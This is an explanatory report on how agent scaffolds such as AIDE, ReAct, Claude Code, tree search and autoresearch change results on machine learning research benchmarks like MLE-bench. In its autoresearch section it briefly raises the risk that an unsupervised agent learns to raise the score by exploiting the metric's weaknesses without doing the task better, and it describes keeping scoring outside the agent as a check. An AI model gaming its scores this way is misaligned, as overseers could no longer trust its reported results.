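# How much agent scaffolding changes performance on open-ended machine learning research tasks

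## What is an agent scaffold, and how is its effect measured?

An AI research agent is a program that designs, runs and revises machine learning experiments with little or no human help. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained to produce text and code. A language model on its own only responds to prompts, so the agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its task, runs the code it writes, returns the results and determines when the work stops.

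Since 2024, researchers have published many scaffolds for machine learning work. Some are a short loop around the model, while others add search trees, stores of past results and teams of cooperating agents. Scores have climbed over the same period, but the models inside the scaffolds have also improved. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) points out that this makes it hard to credit the gains to scaffold design.

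### The parts of one run

Suppose the task is to recognise plant diseases from photographs of leaves. The agent gets a written description of the task, a folder of labelled photographs, a folder of unlabelled ones, one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip used to train neural networks) and 24 hours. It must submit a file of predicted labels for the unlabelled photographs.

The scaffold sends the model the task description and an instruction to write a program. The model writes a script that trains an image classifier. The scaffold runs the script, which crashes after forty minutes, and sends back the error message. The model repairs the script, and the scaffold records the new version's score on labelled photographs held back from training. The next step is either to improve this version or to start again with another kind of classifier. The cycle repeats until time runs out, and the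 scaffold submits the predictions of the version with the best recorded score.

In this report, the **model** is only the trained network. The **scaffold** is the software that sets the model's prompts, tools, memory and order of work, and picks the final answer. An **agent** is one model and one scaffold, so OpenAI's GPT-4o inside AIDE, a scaffold built for data science competitions, is a different agent from GPT-4o inside OpenHands, a scaffold for general programming. The **execution infrastructure** is the machines, containers (sealed-off software environments), code editor and scoring code that run the experiments.

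Infrastructure needs a separate term because it can change scores even when the agent's strategy stays the same. For example, a container with too little memory can crash a good script. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, gained about ten percentage points by running AIDE's design with the same model in their own environment, although they also used a much larger GPU than the original experiment.

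Researchers use the terms "scaffold" and "harness" differently. Brilliantov and colleagues use "harness" for the outer program that queries the model, runs its code and organises the search. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the algorithm that explores possible solutions and "harness" for the system that runs that algorithm. By that definition, AIDE and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are harnesses. Here, "scaffold" means both the algorithm and the software that carries it out, and "execution infrastructure" means what that software runs on.

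### What makes the tasks open-ended

An open-ended machine learning task has no clear stopping point, unlike a bug fix, where the programmer can stop when the tests pass. Nobody knows the best achievable score, and a better classifier may always exist.

Feedback is also slow and noisy. Training one candidate can take hours, and *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that on heavy tasks an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can try only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. The score on held-back data is an estimate from a limited sample, and it shifts with how the script splits the data and with the random numbers used in training. A bug in the agent's own scoring code can also give a worthless solution a perfect score.

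The agent has to decide how to use its limited time. It could use ten hours to train one large classifier or twenty small ones, and any time it spends debugging leaves less for new ideas. Either the model or the scaffold can make these decisions, which is a reason to expect the scaffold to affect performance.

### The main kinds of test

Most of the evidence comes from competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions into an offline benchmark. Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so in those cases the benchmark uses new test sets split from the public training data. It ranks each submission against the saved human leaderboard. Agents can check a submission's format, but they never see its test score.

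Of the 75 tasks, 22 are low complexity, 38 are medium and 15 are high. A task is low complexity if an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. The 22 low-complexity tasks form MLE-bench Lite, a subset that is cheaper to run. Another subset, which OpenAI used in its GPT-5 system card, has 30 tasks: 5 low, 20 medium and 5 high. Brilliantov and colleagues use this 30-task subset with one task replaced.

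Some of the benchmark's tasks are defective. Its public code page and leaderboard, *mle bench*, lists several competitions whose files reveal the test answers. Chan and colleagues, who maintain the page, have postponed repairs to avoid invalidating existing entries. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four broken tasks before comparing published scaffolds.

In other benchmarks, the agent must **improve on a baseline**. One task in *FML-bench* (2026) gives it a standard method for training an image classifier, and it must achieve higher accuracy on images where the misleading cues in the training data no longer hold. It is harder to **match a published best result**. AIRS-Bench has 20 such tasks, drawn from 17 papers, and gives the agent no starting code. NatureBench, which Brilliantov and colleagues use alongside MLE-bench, takes its targets from recent papers in Nature-family journals. Unlike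 MLE-bench, it lets agents query their real score as often as they like.

**Paper reproduction** tests require the agent to rebuild work that others have already described. PaperBench, the best-known example, breaks 20 conference papers into 8,316 grading items. These tests are the least open-ended of the four kinds because the agent knows what it should find.

### Scores

The headline number on MLE-bench is the **medal rate**, the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal. For T tasks, with mₜ medals in nₜ runs of task t:

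medal rate = (100 / T) × Σₜ (mₜ / nₜ)

The bar for a medal depends on how many teams enter the competition. With fewer than 250 teams, bronze goes to the top 40%. With 250 to 999 teams, it goes to the top 100 teams, and with 1,000 or more, it goes to the top 10%.

The **percentile rank** uses the whole leaderboard. If a competition has N entries and the agent would have come in at rank R, with 1 the best, then

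P = 100 (N − R) / (N − 1)

An agent that places 32nd of 80 wins bronze with a percentile rank of 61, but in a field of 2,000 the last bronze place is 200th, a percentile rank of 90. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank because a medal is all or nothing. A rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task can leave the medal rate unchanged, while a tiny change near the cut-off can win or lose a medal. Percentile points are harder to gain near the top, though, because the competitors there are stronger.

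Where no human leaderboard exists, researchers use **normalized improvement**. In its simplest form, with s the agent's score, b the baseline and s* a reference such as the best published result:

normalized improvement = (s − b) / (s* − b)

If the baseline accuracy is 0.70 and the published best is 0.80, an agent that reaches 0.75 scores 0.5. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because both differences change sign. The score depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. Lupidi and colleagues put the weakest valid solution at 0 and the human best at 1, so the same agent would score higher on their scale than on one that starts from a competent baseline. Older work often used a threshold instead. MLAgentBench, an early benchmark of 13 tasks, counted a success when the agent beat the supplied baseline by at least 10%.

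All of these measures depend on which submission is scored. The agent normally submits the version that scores best on validation data, a held-back part of the training data. Researchers can also check the hidden test scores afterwards and report the agent's best version, which they call oracle selection. The difference between the two scores is the selection gap. Comparing one scaffold's oracle score with another's self-selected score is an error, because the first measures the best version the agent found and the second measures the version a user would have received.

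### Three kinds of comparison

The most direct evidence comes from running one model under several scaffolds, as Chan and colleagues did with GPT-4o and three scaffolds. This can show which complete agent does better with that model, but not why, because scaffolds differ in dozens of details at once. One of the three often opened files thousands of lines long and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in. A fault like that lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the scaffold's general design. Scaffolds may also be tuned unevenly. Brilliantov and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own study, which compares a scaffold they built with four built by other teams.

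A ranking found with one model may also fail to hold for the next. To detect this, researchers need at least two models crossed with two scaffolds, A and B:

interaction = (A with model 2 − A with model 1) − (B with model 2 − B with model 1)

A value near zero means that the better model helps both scaffolds equally. Single-model studies cannot compute it, however many scaffolds they include.

Changing one part at a time, known as ablation, gives better evidence of what causes a difference in performance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues start from their full system and remove single components. Toledo and colleagues hold the search rule fixed and change the set of steps it can use. Brilliantov and colleagues start with a simple system and add parts. Removing a part measures its value when all the others are present, so if two parts do the same job, each will look useless when removed alone.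 A part can also look essential merely because the designers tuned everything else around it. An ablation that finds a component necessary in one system is therefore weak evidence that it would help in another.

**Public leaderboards** are the easiest evidence to find and the hardest to interpret. These entries come from the MLE-bench leaderboard:

| Scaffold | Model | Hours | Entry date | Medal rate, 75 tasks (%) |
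|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | October 2024 | 8.6 |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | May 2025 | 22.4 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | September 2025 | 35.1 |
| PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | January 2026 | 52.0 |
| PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 | January 2026 | 61.3 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 12 | February 2026 | 61.3 |
| Disarray | four models together | 24 | February 2026 | 77.8 |

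The top and bottom rows differ in scaffold, model and sixteen months of engineering. The leaderboard has no column for hardware, and Disarray's entry is also marked for known use of leaked test labels. The two PiEvolve rows make a more useful comparison. The entry with twelve more hours scored nine points higher, which is about the gain many papers claim for a new design. Leaderboards show what the best complete systems can reach, but not how much the scaffold contributed. Careful authors therefore keep the two kinds of number apart. The main results table in *MARS* (2026), for example, lists official leaderboard scores separately from runs in a single controlled environment.

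### Equal budgets

Almost any agent improves with more time or more attempts, so a comparison of scaffolds is only fair at an equal budget. That budget can be measured in GPU-hours, elapsed time, tokens (the fragments of text that model providers charge for) or number of experiments, and runs that match on one measure can differ on another. For example, eight GPUs running for three hours and one GPU running for a day both use 24 GPU-hours, but the second takes eight times as long.

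Each way of equalising budgets favours some scaffolds over others. Equal hours favour a scaffold that runs many experiments in parallel, if it is allowed the extra GPUs, while equal numbers of steps favour one that counts a long session of testing and debugging as a single step. Brilliantov and colleagues fix the model, the hours and the hardware, but not the tokens. Their simple agent's model usage cost about six times as much as one rival's, although GPU rental still made up most of the total cost. Rankings can also change during a run, so a result at 3 hours may not hold at 24.

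Repeated attempts are a budget too. If c of n recorded runs on a task won a medal, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would win is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the benchmark averages the result over tasks. For o1-preview with AIDE, Chan and colleagues found that going from one attempt to eight doubled the figure, from 16.9% to 34.1%. A scaffold that quietly makes eight attempts and keeps the best will beat one that makes a single attempt, even if nothing else about it is better.

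### Run-to-run noise

The same agent on the same task gives different results each time, because the model samples its output at random and small early differences can change the rest of the run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of scaffold and model 52 times. They scored the program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that kept to the task's data rules, the typical standard deviation within one pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two scaffolds on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker scaffold scored higher in 28 to 44% of possible draws.

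Their rule of thumb for the number of runs each agent needs is

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the runs. For the scaffolds in their study the answer ranged from about 39 to 113.

That is one task, and averaging over a benchmark of 75 tasks removes much of the noise, but not all of it. The maintainers of MLE-bench advise at least three runs per task, and Brilliantov and colleagues observe that published studies rarely use more, although the margins they report can be smaller than the run-to-run spread. Three runs also give a poor estimate of that spread. For example, Disarray's score on the Lite tasks is reported as 90.91 ± 0.00, which means only that each of its few runs won medals on 20 of the 22 tasks.

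Compute limits how many times a scaffold can be tested. One pass through MLE-bench at 24 hours per task takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Toledo and colleagues chose the 22 Lite tasks so that they could run each one 20 times, which makes their estimates more precise but restricts them to easier problems. Brilliantov and colleagues gain precision with fewer runs by comparing scaffolds task by task and averaging the differences, so that variation in difficulty between tasks cancels out. They then resample the recorded runs many times to get a 95% interval, and treat a difference as real only if the interval excludes zero. Their resampling keeps the list of tasks fixed, so the interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

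## How do the main kinds of scaffold work?

All scaffolds prompt the model, run its code and return the results. They differ in what they put in the prompt and in whether the model or a fixed rule in the software picks the next step. The model makes nearly every choice in the simplest designs, while in the most structured ones it only writes the code for a step the software has already picked.

### The ReAct loop

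The simplest scaffold in wide use is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model reasons about the task, takes an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and repeats.

```
history = task description
repeat until the model submits or the budget runs out:
    thought, action = model(history)
    result = run(action)
    history = history + thought + action + result
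```

On the leaf-disease task, a model in this loop might list the image folder, write a training script, run it, read the accuracy, lower the learning rate and run it again. The scaffold handles a six-hour training run the same way it handles a directory listing, as an action that returns some output. It keeps no list of candidate solutions. If accuracy falls after an edit, the model has to detect the drop itself, and it can easily restore the earlier version only if it saved a copy.

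The ReAct loop isn't specific to machine learning, so it works on almost any task. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, uses ReAct as one of its two default scaffolds. In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) point out that the loop's growing history eventually fills the context window, and that the loop has no principled way to break up a problem, even one with a clear structure.

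### General coding agents

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is a ReAct loop with better tools and a much longer prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step. Codex first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, the permissions for shell commands, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and the user's request. The model then either calls a tool or writes a message to the user. If it calls a tool, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it writes a message, the turn ends. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

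Codex's tools include a shell, web search and a planning tool, which holds a to-do list that the model can update as it works. According to METR, Codex also has a more sophisticated file editor than METR's ReAct scaffold.

Because each prompt repeats everything before it, long sessions can become expensive. If 200 tool calls each add 1,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens, but the prompts add up to about 20 million. Codex reduces this cost by adding new material at the end of the prompt wherever it can, which lets the model provider reuse earlier computation. When the history passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the full log with a shorter version. The model can then draw on an earlier experiment only if the shorter version preserves it or the model looks it up in a file.

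Claude Code runs on a similar loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to METR, the main structural difference from Codex is that Claude Code's main agent can start subagents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. A subagent works from its own prompt and history and then reports back, so a search through fifty files need not fill the main agent's context window.

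Each maker has optimised its product for its own models, and both products' prompts tell the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks. METR saw a drawback of these lists when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. In one run the model wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report addressed to a user, sometimes offering further help, although no user was present.

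People mostly use these tools interactively, checking the work and replying. That suits programming better than open-ended research. If the model writes its final message two hours into a task that allows 24 hours, the turn ends unless an outer program tells the model to continue.

### AIDE's tree of scripts

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, takes most of these choices away from the model. Each candidate solution is one complete Python script, which trains a classifier, measures its accuracy on held-back data and writes the file of predictions. Jiang and colleagues treat the task as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the script with the highest score. They assume that a script's score depends only on the script, not on what the agent did beforehand. The scaffold can therefore return to any earlier script without replaying the conversation that produced it.

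AIDE stores every script in a tree, with an empty solution at the root. An arrow from one script to another means that the second is an attempt to repair or improve the first.

```
tree = empty root
repeat until the budget runs out:
    if the tree has too few first drafts:
        new = draft(summary of past attempts)
    else if a broken script has repair attempts left:
        new = debug(broken script, its error log)
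    else:
        new = improve(best-scoring script, summary)
    run new and record its score or error
    add new to the tree under its parent
submit the best-scoring script
```

In the draft step, the scaffold prompts the model for a short plan and a program that implements it. In the debug step, it gives the model the error log and prompts it for a repair that keeps the overall approach. In the improve step, it prompts the model for exactly one change, such as a different optimiser, so that it is easier to attribute any difference in the score to that change.

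In each prompt, AIDE also replaces the full log with a summary of past attempts, including their scores, important settings and debugging hints. The prompt also contains a short preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names. It still grows as attempts accumulate, but much more slowly than a ReAct history.

Suppose AIDE starts the leaf-disease task with three drafts. The first scores 0.81, the second crashes and the third scores 0.84. AIDE repairs the second, which then scores 0.79. It then adds rotated copies of the photographs to the third, which raises the score to 0.87. Next it tries larger images, but the script runs out of memory. The repaired version works but scores only 0.86, so AIDE goes back to the 0.87 script and tries a different change. In a ReAct loop, the model itself would have to decide to go back and undo the edits.

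The score that guides the search comes from code the model wrote, so a scoring bug can misdirect all of it. In the version Toledo and colleagues tested, each script runs a five-fold cross-validation and prints the result. The script divides the training data into five parts, trains five times with a different part held back each time, and averages the scores. A second model, GPT-4o, reads the output and extracts the score.

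The details of AIDE vary between studies. Jiang and colleagues' version repairs a broken script whenever there is one that hasn't reached a set limit on repair attempts. The version in *FML-bench* does so only with a certain probability, and picks the broken script at random. Toledo and colleagues set that probability to 1 to match the earlier MLE-bench experiments. Agents called "AIDE" in two different papers may therefore split the same 24 hours differently between repairs and improvements.

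### A scaffold as a search algorithm

Toledo and colleagues turned AIDE's design into a general description. They represent a run as a growing graph in which each node is a solution and each arrow is a step from one solution to another. Five parts then define the scaffold:

1. The **score**, F(v), estimates how good solution v is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is usually a validation score.
2. The **search policy** picks the solution, or solutions, to work on next.
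3. The **operators** are the available steps. Each one takes existing solutions and produces a new one.
4. The **operator rule** picks which operator to apply.
5. The **stopping rule** ends the search, for example when time runs out.

In AIDE, the score is the cross-validation result and the search policy picks

v* = the v with the highest F(v)

except when there is a broken script to repair. The operators are draft, debug and improve, along with the summary step, which Toledo and colleagues count as a memory operator. The operator rule is the fixed sequence of "if" statements in the pseudocode above, and the search stops at a limit on time or on the number of scripts.

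Most operators are prompt templates. In their draft template, Toledo and colleagues tell the model that it is a Kaggle grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank for competitors, and ask it for one new idea with one script. The template also has slots for the task description, an overview of the data, the ideas already tried and the time limit. The search policy uses only the scores and the shape of the graph, so researchers can change either the policy or the templates without changing the other.

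Toledo and colleagues wrote their own operators, which they call the AIRA set, and combined them with several search policies. One difference from AIDE is the memory given to the model. The AIRA improve operator shows the model only the earlier attempts to improve the same script, while AIDE's shows a summary of everything so far. The AIRA debug operator shows the previous attempts to fix the same bug, so that the model does not keep making and undoing the same change.

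An operator can also be a complete agent. Toledo and colleagues suggest handing the coding and debugging steps to a software engineering agent. A single "improve" step could then include dozens of edits and test runs. AIRA₂, a later system by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, also adds parallel workers and hidden scoring.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A greedy policy like AIDE's can commit too early. If one draft starts slightly ahead, its branch may receive all the remaining time, even if another draft had more room to improve. Monte Carlo tree search sets aside some effort for branches that the search has visited less often. Each round of the version by Toledo and colleagues has four stages:

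1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move to the child with the highest value under the formula below. Repeat until reaching a script with no children.
2. **Expansion.** Apply an operator to that script five times, producing five new scripts. If one crashes, debug it until it works or the repair budget runs out. The limit is ten scripts or twelve hours.
3. **Evaluation.** Run the new scripts and record their validation scores.
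4. **Backup.** Add each score to the running average of every script on the path back to the root.

The method is best known from programs that play board games, which traditionally judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end. Toledo and colleagues instead judge a script by its validation score.

The formula for a script v with parent u is

value(v) = Q(v) + c √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

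Here Q(v) is the average score in v's branch, N(v) is the number of visits to that branch, and N(u) is the number of visits to the parent. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits, whose averages are less certain. The constant c scales the bonus, and Toledo and colleagues set it to 0.25 by default.

Take two first drafts, A and B, under a root with 11 visits. A's branch has had 9 visits and averages 0.80, while B's has had 2 and averages 0.70. A greedy rule picks A because 0.80 is higher. With the formula,

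A: 0.80 + 0.25 × √(ln 11 / 9) ≈ 0.80 + 0.13 = 0.93

B: 0.70 + 0.25 × √(ln 11 / 2) ≈ 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97

so tree search picks B. For these numbers B wins whenever c is above about 0.17. With c = 0 the bonus disappears, and the formula picks A again.

Suppose the search now adds one script to B's branch, and it scores 0.60. B's average falls to about 0.67, its visits rise to 3, and its value drops to 0.89. A's value hardly changes, so the search goes back to A. If the new script had scored 0.90 instead, B's value would have risen to 0.99 and the search would have stayed with B. A weak branch therefore uses up a few experiments, and a branch with low early scores can still become the search's main focus if its later scripts score well.

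Besides using the bonus, tree search differs from AIDE by comparing branch averages as it moves down the tree, rather than individual scripts. If a branch contains one excellent script and many poor ones, AIDE will pick the excellent script immediately, but in tree search the poor scripts will lower the branch's average.

The formula also needs scores on a consistent scale. A bonus of 0.27 is large compared with an accuracy but negligible compared with a house-price error of 20,000 dollars. Toledo and colleagues therefore rescale all scores using the lowest and highest values so far in the run. If the worst script has an accuracy of 0.78 and the best 0.82, those become 0 and 1, and a gain of one percentage point becomes 0.25. The 0.80 and 0.70 in the example represent rescaled scores. Whether the extra exploration improves the final results depends partly on the operators.

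### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search replaces the tree with a population of solutions of fixed size. In the version by Toledo and colleagues, the chance that a solution becomes a parent is proportional to its score:

probability of picking v = F(v) / (sum of F over the population)

If four solutions score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores total 2.0, so their chances of being picked as the parent are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The best solution is the most likely parent, but the search picks another one 55% of the time.

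The scaffold then applies one of two operators, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Improve works as in AIDE. Crossover prompts the model to combine the best ideas from two parents, for example the image preprocessing from one and the network from the other. The scaffold debugs any broken parents first. The new solutions replace the lowest-scoring members of the population.

The whole population can turn into copies of the current leader. To prevent this, OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, splits the population into separate "islands", each with a five-by-five grid that sorts programs by their length and by how much their code differs from others', according to *FML-bench*. A new program competes only with the one already in its cell, so a short, unusual program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. The search picks parents from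 a shared archive of the best programs 70% of the time, at random from the island 20% of the time, and with score-weighted odds the remaining 10%. At regular intervals, each island passes its best programs to its neighbours.

### Autoresearch, a hill-climber

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took the opposite approach in *autoresearch* (2026), which gives the agent a small program that trains a language model on one GPU and tells it to keep improving the program. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the network and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-English instructions, which the human user writes and revises.

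```
current = starting program
repeat until someone stops the run:
    new = current with one edit by the agent
    train new for 5 minutes and measure its score
    if new scores better: current = new
    otherwise: discard new
```

The score is bits per byte on unseen text, which measures how well the trained network predicts that text. Lower is better. The score does not depend on the size of the network's vocabulary (the set of tokens it works with), so it allows a fair comparison of different network designs. Every experiment gets the same five minutes, so a larger network has to learn enough to make up for its slower training. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 improvements. Those changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by about 11%.

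This method is hill-climbing. It keeps only one current solution and discards any change that fails to improve it, so it can miss improvements that need two changes. Suppose a deeper network would help, but only with a lower learning rate. If the agent makes the network deeper first, the score gets worse and the method discards the change before the agent can try the lower rate. AIDE would keep the deeper network in its tree, but its greedy policy would not return to it while another script scored higher, so AIDE can get stuck in much the same way. It does have other advantages over a pure hill-climber, such as several different starting drafts.

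In Karpathy's repository, a coding agent runs the loop itself, without a separate search program. The user opens Claude Code, Codex or a similar tool in the folder and tells it to read the instructions. *RoboPhD* (2026) describes the original as a single Claude Code session, so the agent can consult its conversation history and its log of past experiments when it picks the next edit. The version in *FML-bench* applies the accept-or-discard rule in software and keeps only the current program between steps. Results for "Autoresearch" can therefore refer to either a coding agent following written instructions or a fixed algorithm that calls a model.

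The pattern can work on any task with a fast, automatic score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses it to build software that matches noisy transcripts of Quran recitations to the standard text. That study raises the concern that, over hundreds of unsupervised decisions, an agent may learn to raise the score without doing the intended task better. Freezing the scoring file stops the agent from editing the score directly, but not from finding changes that exploit the score's weaknesses.

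### Designs with several agents

In many designs with several agents, the "agents" are copies of one model with different prompts. METR's Triframe, the other of its two default scaffolds, uses three kinds:

```
repeat until the model submits or the budget runs out:
    advice = advisor(history)
    proposals = several actors(history, advice), in parallel
    ratings = several raters(history, proposals), in parallel
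    run the highest-rated proposal and add the result to history
```

The advisor suggests a strategy, each actor proposes an action, and the raters compare the proposals. With three actors and two raters, every action takes six model calls. The rest of the loop is the same as in ReAct.

Triframe compares options before running them, while AIDE runs each script first and compares the results. When one experiment takes four hours, it makes sense to spend a few extra minutes rejecting bad ideas beforehand. But the ratings are only predictions, and if the raters and actors are the same model, the raters may miss the same problems the actors did.

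Other designs divide a project by role. One agent might read the literature and propose an idea, a second write the code, a third check the results and a fourth write the report. *FML-bench* puts Agent Laboratory in this group. R&D-Agent splits the work more simply, into research (proposing ideas) and development (turning them into working code). In the general description, each role is an operator with its own prompt, and the operator rule is the order in which the roles take over. Specialisation keeps each prompt short and focused, but every handover can lose information. If the coding agent reports only that an idea "did not work", the agent that proposes ideas cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug.

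The AI Scientist, a system for automating whole research projects from the idea to the written paper, has used two different structures. The first version generates a batch of ideas at the start and tests them one after another. Nothing it learns from one idea affects the next. The second version replaces this with a tree search in four stages, and the *FML-bench* adaptation gives each stage a fixed share of the budget:

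| Stage | Share of steps | Steps out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Get a basic version working | 10% | 10 |
| Tune its settings | 20% | 20 |
| Try new research ideas | 50% | 50 |
| Test which parts matter and refine | 20% | 20 |

Within each stage, the search always extends the solution with the best score, as AIDE does. The model keeps a journal of what has worked and what has failed, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt when the model writes new code. The journal can change what the model tries, but not which solution the search extends. The stages guarantee that half the budget goes to new ideas, even if adjusting settings would have given quicker gains. The search moves to the next stage at a fixed point, whether or not the current stage has achieved its purpose.

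*FML-bench* removed literature search, paper writing and automated reviewing from the systems it adapted, to compare only their search strategies. Its results for The AI Scientist therefore apply to that system's search strategy, not to the full system.

### Fixed rules and free choices

All these designs fit the five-part description, but some fit more naturally than others:

| Design | Score | Search policy | Operators | Operator rule | Stopping rule |
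|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None built in | Continue from the current files | Any tool action | Model decides | Model submits, or budget ends |
| Codex, Claude Code | None built in | Continue from the current files | Tools; subagents in Claude Code | Model decides | Model writes a final message |
| AIDE | Validation score | Best script, after repairs | Draft, debug, improve, summary | Fixed | Time or script limit |
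| Monte Carlo tree search | Branch average | Average plus bonus | AIRA set | Fixed | Time or script limit |
| Evolutionary search | Validation score | Random, weighted by score | AIRA set plus crossover | Fixed odds | Time or script limit |
| Autoresearch | Bits per byte | Current version only | Edit one file | Model picks the edit | User stops the run |
| Triframe | Raters' view of each proposal | Continue from the current files | Any tool action | Highest rating | Model submits, or budget ends |
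| The AI Scientist v2 | Validation score | Best solution in the stage | Steps for each stage | Fixed by stage | Step limit |

A coding agent's software contains no search policy, so the model has to direct the search itself. If Claude Code trains six classifiers, writes their scores in a file and returns to the second-best because it looks more promising, it is doing a kind of tree search. The quality of that search depends on the model, whereas AIDE applies the same policy to any model. Comparing AIDE with Claude Code therefore partly means comparing a fixed policy with the model's own choices.

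*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) argues that fixed rules can make an agent more reliable and its research easier to follow. It also notes that they make it harder to separate the scaffold's contribution from the underlying agent's ability.

Some recent systems combine the two approaches. *ATTUNE* (2026), which speeds up the training of large language models, lets a coding agent run the search in a reason-and-act loop. The agent forms a hypothesis about what is slowing the training down, changes one thing and measures the result. To choose its next experiment, it can consult a catalogue of possible changes, a record of past runs and the source code of the training software. Software outside the agent controls the scoring, so the agent cannot declare its own experiment a success. This software rejects settings that would change the goal of the training,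 determines which measurements count, and picks the leading candidate.

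## How large were the differences in the first comparisons?

The first evidence on how much these designs matter came from the benchmarks MLE-bench and RE-Bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025. Their scores are now out of date. The best agent in the original MLE-bench study won medals in 16.9% of the 75 competitions, with 24 hours for each. A Huawei system described in *ScienceFlow* (2026) won medals in 70.2% of them with the same time limit, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and up to two GPUs. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reached 76.0% with 48 hours per competition, though that figure comes from a single run.

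The early studies are still useful because MLE-bench and PaperBench in particular ran the same model in more than one scaffold, which leaderboard entries rarely do.

### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB, the general-purpose agent that came with the older MLAgentBench. Each agent had 24 hours and a machine with one GPU. The researchers then ran AIDE with other models.

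| Scaffold | Model | Runs per competition | Valid submissions (%) | Medal rate (%) | Medals per 100 valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 16 | 82.8 | 16.9 | 20 |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 36 | 54.9 | 8.7 | 16 |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 51.1 | 7.6 | 15 |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 11 |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 3 | 52.0 | 4.4 | 8 |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 3 | 44.3 | 0.8 | 2 |

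Moving GPT-4o from OpenHands to AIDE doubled its medal rate. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, nearly doubled it again. In percentage points, changing the model added more (8.2) than changing the scaffold (4.3). Given the standard errors, the scaffold's effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points and the model's from about 6 to 11. Still, someone using GPT-4o in late 2024 would have gained far more by switching to AIDE than by switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about the same as GPT-4o inside AIDE.

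The gap between AIDE and MLAB looks much larger, at eleven to one, but that ratio is unreliable because MLAB won so few medals. Its medal rate of 0.8% is less than one medal per pass through the 75 competitions. The leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain lists MLAB at 1.6% and AIDE at 8.6%, which cuts the ratio to about five to one. The difference hardly changes, at 7 or 8 percentage points.

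Most of AIDE's lead over OpenHands came from low-complexity competitions, where GPT-4o won medals in 19.0% of attempts with AIDE and 11.5% with OpenHands. On medium-complexity ones, the rates were 3.2% and 2.2%, too close to tell apart. The lead also varied by type of data. In signal processing, AIDE won medals in 29.9% of attempts and OpenHands in none, but on tabular data they were nearly level, at 18.8% and 20.0%. In text classification, OpenHands was ahead, 8.6% to 1.2%. With only three OpenHands runs, this difference may be chance, but the results do not show that AIDE was better for every kind of problem.

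### Missing submissions and weak submissions

An agent can miss a medal because it makes no valid submission or because its submission isn't good enough. GPT-4o's valid-submission rate was only 44% to 55% across the three scaffolds. All the agents could check their file's format as often as they liked, but Chan and colleagues report that the agents did not always do so, even though the prompts encouraged it.

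These failures explain very little of the gap between scaffolds. AIDE outperformed OpenHands almost entirely because its valid submissions were better. If OpenHands had produced valid submissions as often as AIDE, and the same share of them had won medals as before, its medal rate would have risen from 4.4% to about 4.6%, still far below AIDE's 8.7%.

By the same calculation, however, more than half of o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o in AIDE came from producing valid submissions more often. GPT-4o's medal rate would have been about 13.1% if it had matched o1-preview's valid-submission rate. This estimate is probably too high, because the competitions where GPT-4o failed to submit were likely harder than average.

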